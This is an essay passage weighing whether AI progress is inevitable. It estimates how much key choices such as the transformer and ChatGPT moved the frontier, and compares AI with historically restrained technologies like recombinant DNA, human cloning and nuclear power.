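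The decision to build much larger models is easier to date. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Other companies were already scaling up, but more slowly. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019 and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020. If model size had kept doubling every six months, they would have matched GPT-3 around October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI described it. Huawei announced a model with up to 200 billion parameters after only 11 months, but it had GPT-3 as an example. Two models are very weak evidence of a trend, and without GPT-3's results the other companies might have decided that larger models weren't worth the cost.

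It is harder to say what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 8 to 352, depending on scale. With training compute growing 4.3-fold a year, developers who never found it would have needed one and a half to four extra years of growth to make up the difference. This assumes that investors would have kept paying for larger and larger runs despite disappointing networks, which is doubtful. But other researchers were already working on closely related designs, and Google's staff could have taken the idea to new employers. Google would still have had the transformer, so secrecy might have affected which developer led more than it affected the pace of frontier development.

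Publishing the Chinchilla rule for sizing models mattered less. The rule gave a 3.7-fold gain, equal to about 11 months of growth in compute, and any company that ran enough experiments could have found it.

ChatGPT attracted investment and competitors. Within eight months of its release in November 2022, Microsoft had agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, Google had merged its two main AI laboratories, and Musk had launched xAI. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the release of GPT-4 or Claude in March 2023 might have set off the same rush less than four months later. The rush could also have taken longer to start, because a good model did not guarantee a popular product. Meta released a science chatbot called Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it after three days of criticism. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public for more than a year. Holding ChatGPT back could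 therefore plausibly have delayed the investment boom by up to a year, and the models it funded by the same amount or less.

| Choice or accident | Assumed alternative | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips for games | ordinary processors only | up to 6 years, or 11 at the extreme |
| OpenAI's bet on scale | other companies continue their own trend | 11 to 17 months |
| Publication of the transformer | nobody outside Google finds it | 1.5 to 4 years for other developers |
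| Release of ChatGPT | a later chatbot starts the boom | 4 months to a year |

Even the highest estimates add up to only about 17 years, and that total counts some of the same time twice. For example, the transformer would have been less useful without graphics chips, because much of its advantage comes from doing many calculations at once. All the estimates also assume that somebody else would have carried on the work. If a few disappointing years had led investors to give up on neural networks, the delay could have been much longer, so Drago's "decades" is possible. The choices made since 2017 are better documented and seem to have moved the frontier by a few years at most.

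### Technologies that people held back

Claims about AI's own history depend on imagining what didn't happen. Other technologies offer cases in which people really did hold something back.

| Technology | Incentive to continue | Means of restraint | How long it held | Where it leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | new drugs and scientific fame | voluntary halt, then rules on public funding | halt of 7 months, strict rules until 1979 | private companies, laboratories abroad |
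| Human cloning | small and slow to pay off | national bans, medical norms | since 1997 | cloning of embryos for research |
| Nuclear power (US) | electricity, with coal and gas as substitutes | licensing, lawsuits, public opposition, high costs | about 30 years without a new order | France, China and others kept building |
| Supersonic airliners | a few hours saved per trip | end of US funding in 1971, overland ban in 1973 | until at least 2025 over US land | Concorde flew over oceans until 2003 |

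The closest parallel to a pause in AI development is the pause in recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments in case they created dangerous organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume under safety rules. The US government then made similar rules a condition of its research grants, and relaxed them in 1979, as the feared accidents had not occurred.

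Those rules did not fully constrain the teams racing to produce human insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of DNA that officials hadn't yet certified, and said it destroyed the results when it learned of the problem. A Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules on natural human DNA did not cover, and won the race in 1978. The restraint may have delayed the field by a year or two, and it also affected which method won.

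Human cloning is the strongest example of long restraint. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby has been born, even though the United States has no federal ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace finds it telling that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, without an explicit agreement among them. The restraint on genetic modification failed once, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and China sent him to prison.

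Nuclear power and supersonic travel had weaker restraints and stronger economic problems. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs had soared. Safety rules caused some of those costs, so the effects of regulation and economics are hard to separate. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* counts nuclear power as a long-term pause that existing institutions achieved. Concorde could legally fly over the Atlantic for 27 years, but only two airlines ever bought it. The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025, but Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have failed even without the ban.

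Barnett and colleagues think cases like these prove little. Countries without reactors can burn coal, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They regard nuclear weapons as the proper test, because the weapons had no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Similarly, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread across the internet within a few years.

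Drago objects that this argument is unfalsifiable, since anyone can say afterwards that a neglected technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. A fair test could judge the advantage by what governments believed at the time. According to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), states began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which did not produce a bomb. Although some of those governments could rely on an ally's weapons, they gave up a technology that nearly everyone thought decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union did not give it up, so restraint limited the bomb's spread but did not prevent its invention. The Soviet Union also ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

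Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, and says that many need much further study. For example, according to one account, electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine. But poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. The list may also be too short, because weapons that a government considered and rejected leave fewer traces than weapons it built, and historians probably miss many of them.

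### Where the comparison with AI fails

When restraint began, none of the four restrained technologies was earning anything close to what AI earns now. Genentech did not exist at the time of Asilomar, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take in about $27 billion a quarter. AI also makes money at each stage of its development, since a model that falls well short of human ability can still bring in billions, while a half-finished supersonic airliner is worthless. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a project needed long development, had no profitable uses along the way, and belonged to a single institution.

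An AI model is also easier to copy than a reactor. Its trained parameters fit in a file that someone can copy in hours, while a country that wants a reactor has to build one. A law that stopped a company from selling a model would do little if the parameters were already public. But copying gives a follower only the leader's current model, so it affects how far followers lag more than how fast the frontier advances.

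The concentrated supply of chips makes restraint easier. A biologist in 1974 could do recombinant DNA experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips that come mostly from TSMC, which relies on ASML's machines. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because few countries have the money, skills and institutions to innovate at the frontier. The US government and a handful of companies could do much to slow frontier AI development if they agreed to.

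Limiting chips is a better way to delay an AI model than to prevent it. Suppose a control held every developer to a thousandth of the compute that a given model would need with today's methods. If training kept becoming three times as efficient every year, someone could build that model after a little over six years. At the tenfold rate in Ho's 2026 estimate, it would take three years. The wait would probably be longer, because better methods often come from large experiments, but it would end unless the limit kept getting stricter.

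### How belief in inevitability affects the pace

Competition depends partly on what people expect their rivals to do. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. They trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 gave the human desire for competitive advantage as one of his reasons for expecting superhuman AI.

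The belief that AI development is inevitable can also discourage regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often implied that nobody could stop AI development. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study connects his view to a belief in inevitability, though he might just have judged that a pause lacked the votes in Congress. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) similarly argues that two essays on artificial general intelligence present the decisions of particular companies and investors as the next step in human history.

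jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, points out that "you can't stop it" is often taken to mean "you should build it as fast as you can". Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. Barnett and colleagues do give a separate argument for speed, which is that automation would bring great wealth and better medicine. That argument has to stand on its own, because even if AI will certainly arrive, it could be better for it to arrive ten years later.

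### Whether, when and in what form

The evidence does not bear equally on the three claims.

| Evidence | Eventual arrival | A given date | A given form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous inventions | supports it for ideas that look important | supports it once many people are searching | little bearing |
| Competition between states and companies | supports it where the advantage is large | supports it only if rivals are close behind | supports it if one form clearly wins |
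| Long waits for possible inventions | little bearing | counts against it | little bearing |
| Restraint of other technologies | counts against it only weakly | counts against it | counts against it |

There is a strong case that AI systems much like today's would have been built eventually. Several companies have built them within months of each other, and Chinese developers have followed about seven months behind with far less compute. The followers did some of this by copying, so they are not fully independent inventors, but they could now continue if the leaders stopped. Human cloning is the only example that suggests the whole world can refuse a technology, and that refusal has lasted only one generation.

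Dates are much less certain. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, notes that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Drago gives the older example of the wheel, which people in ancient Mexico put on toys but not on carts. Forecasts based on the idea that progress is a law of nature have also done badly. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

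How far the date of an AI advance can now be moved depends on how many developers change course. A single company can move it by no more than its lead over competitors, usually a few months, so the advance can be close to inevitable for that company. A government that controlled most of the chips, or several leading companies acting together, could plausibly move it by years.

The case for inevitability is weakest for the form AI takes. Barnett and colleagues give general examples of convergence, such as writing, which appeared on clay in Mesopotamia and bamboo in China. Their claim about AI is more specific. They say that systems that replace workers will win over tools that assist them, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any people. If the cost difference is that large, competition may well lead to replacement in the end. Drago replies that workers will pay for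 tools that keep them competitive, and that this market will be largest while most people still have jobs and money to spend.

Early choices can determine a technology's design for a long time. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use reactors cooled by ordinary water, partly because the US Navy chose that design for submarines in the 1950s. Dafoe suspects that scholars overstate such cases, and that the losing designs often had real faults. Amodei thinks the size of AI's risks depends on how companies train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.
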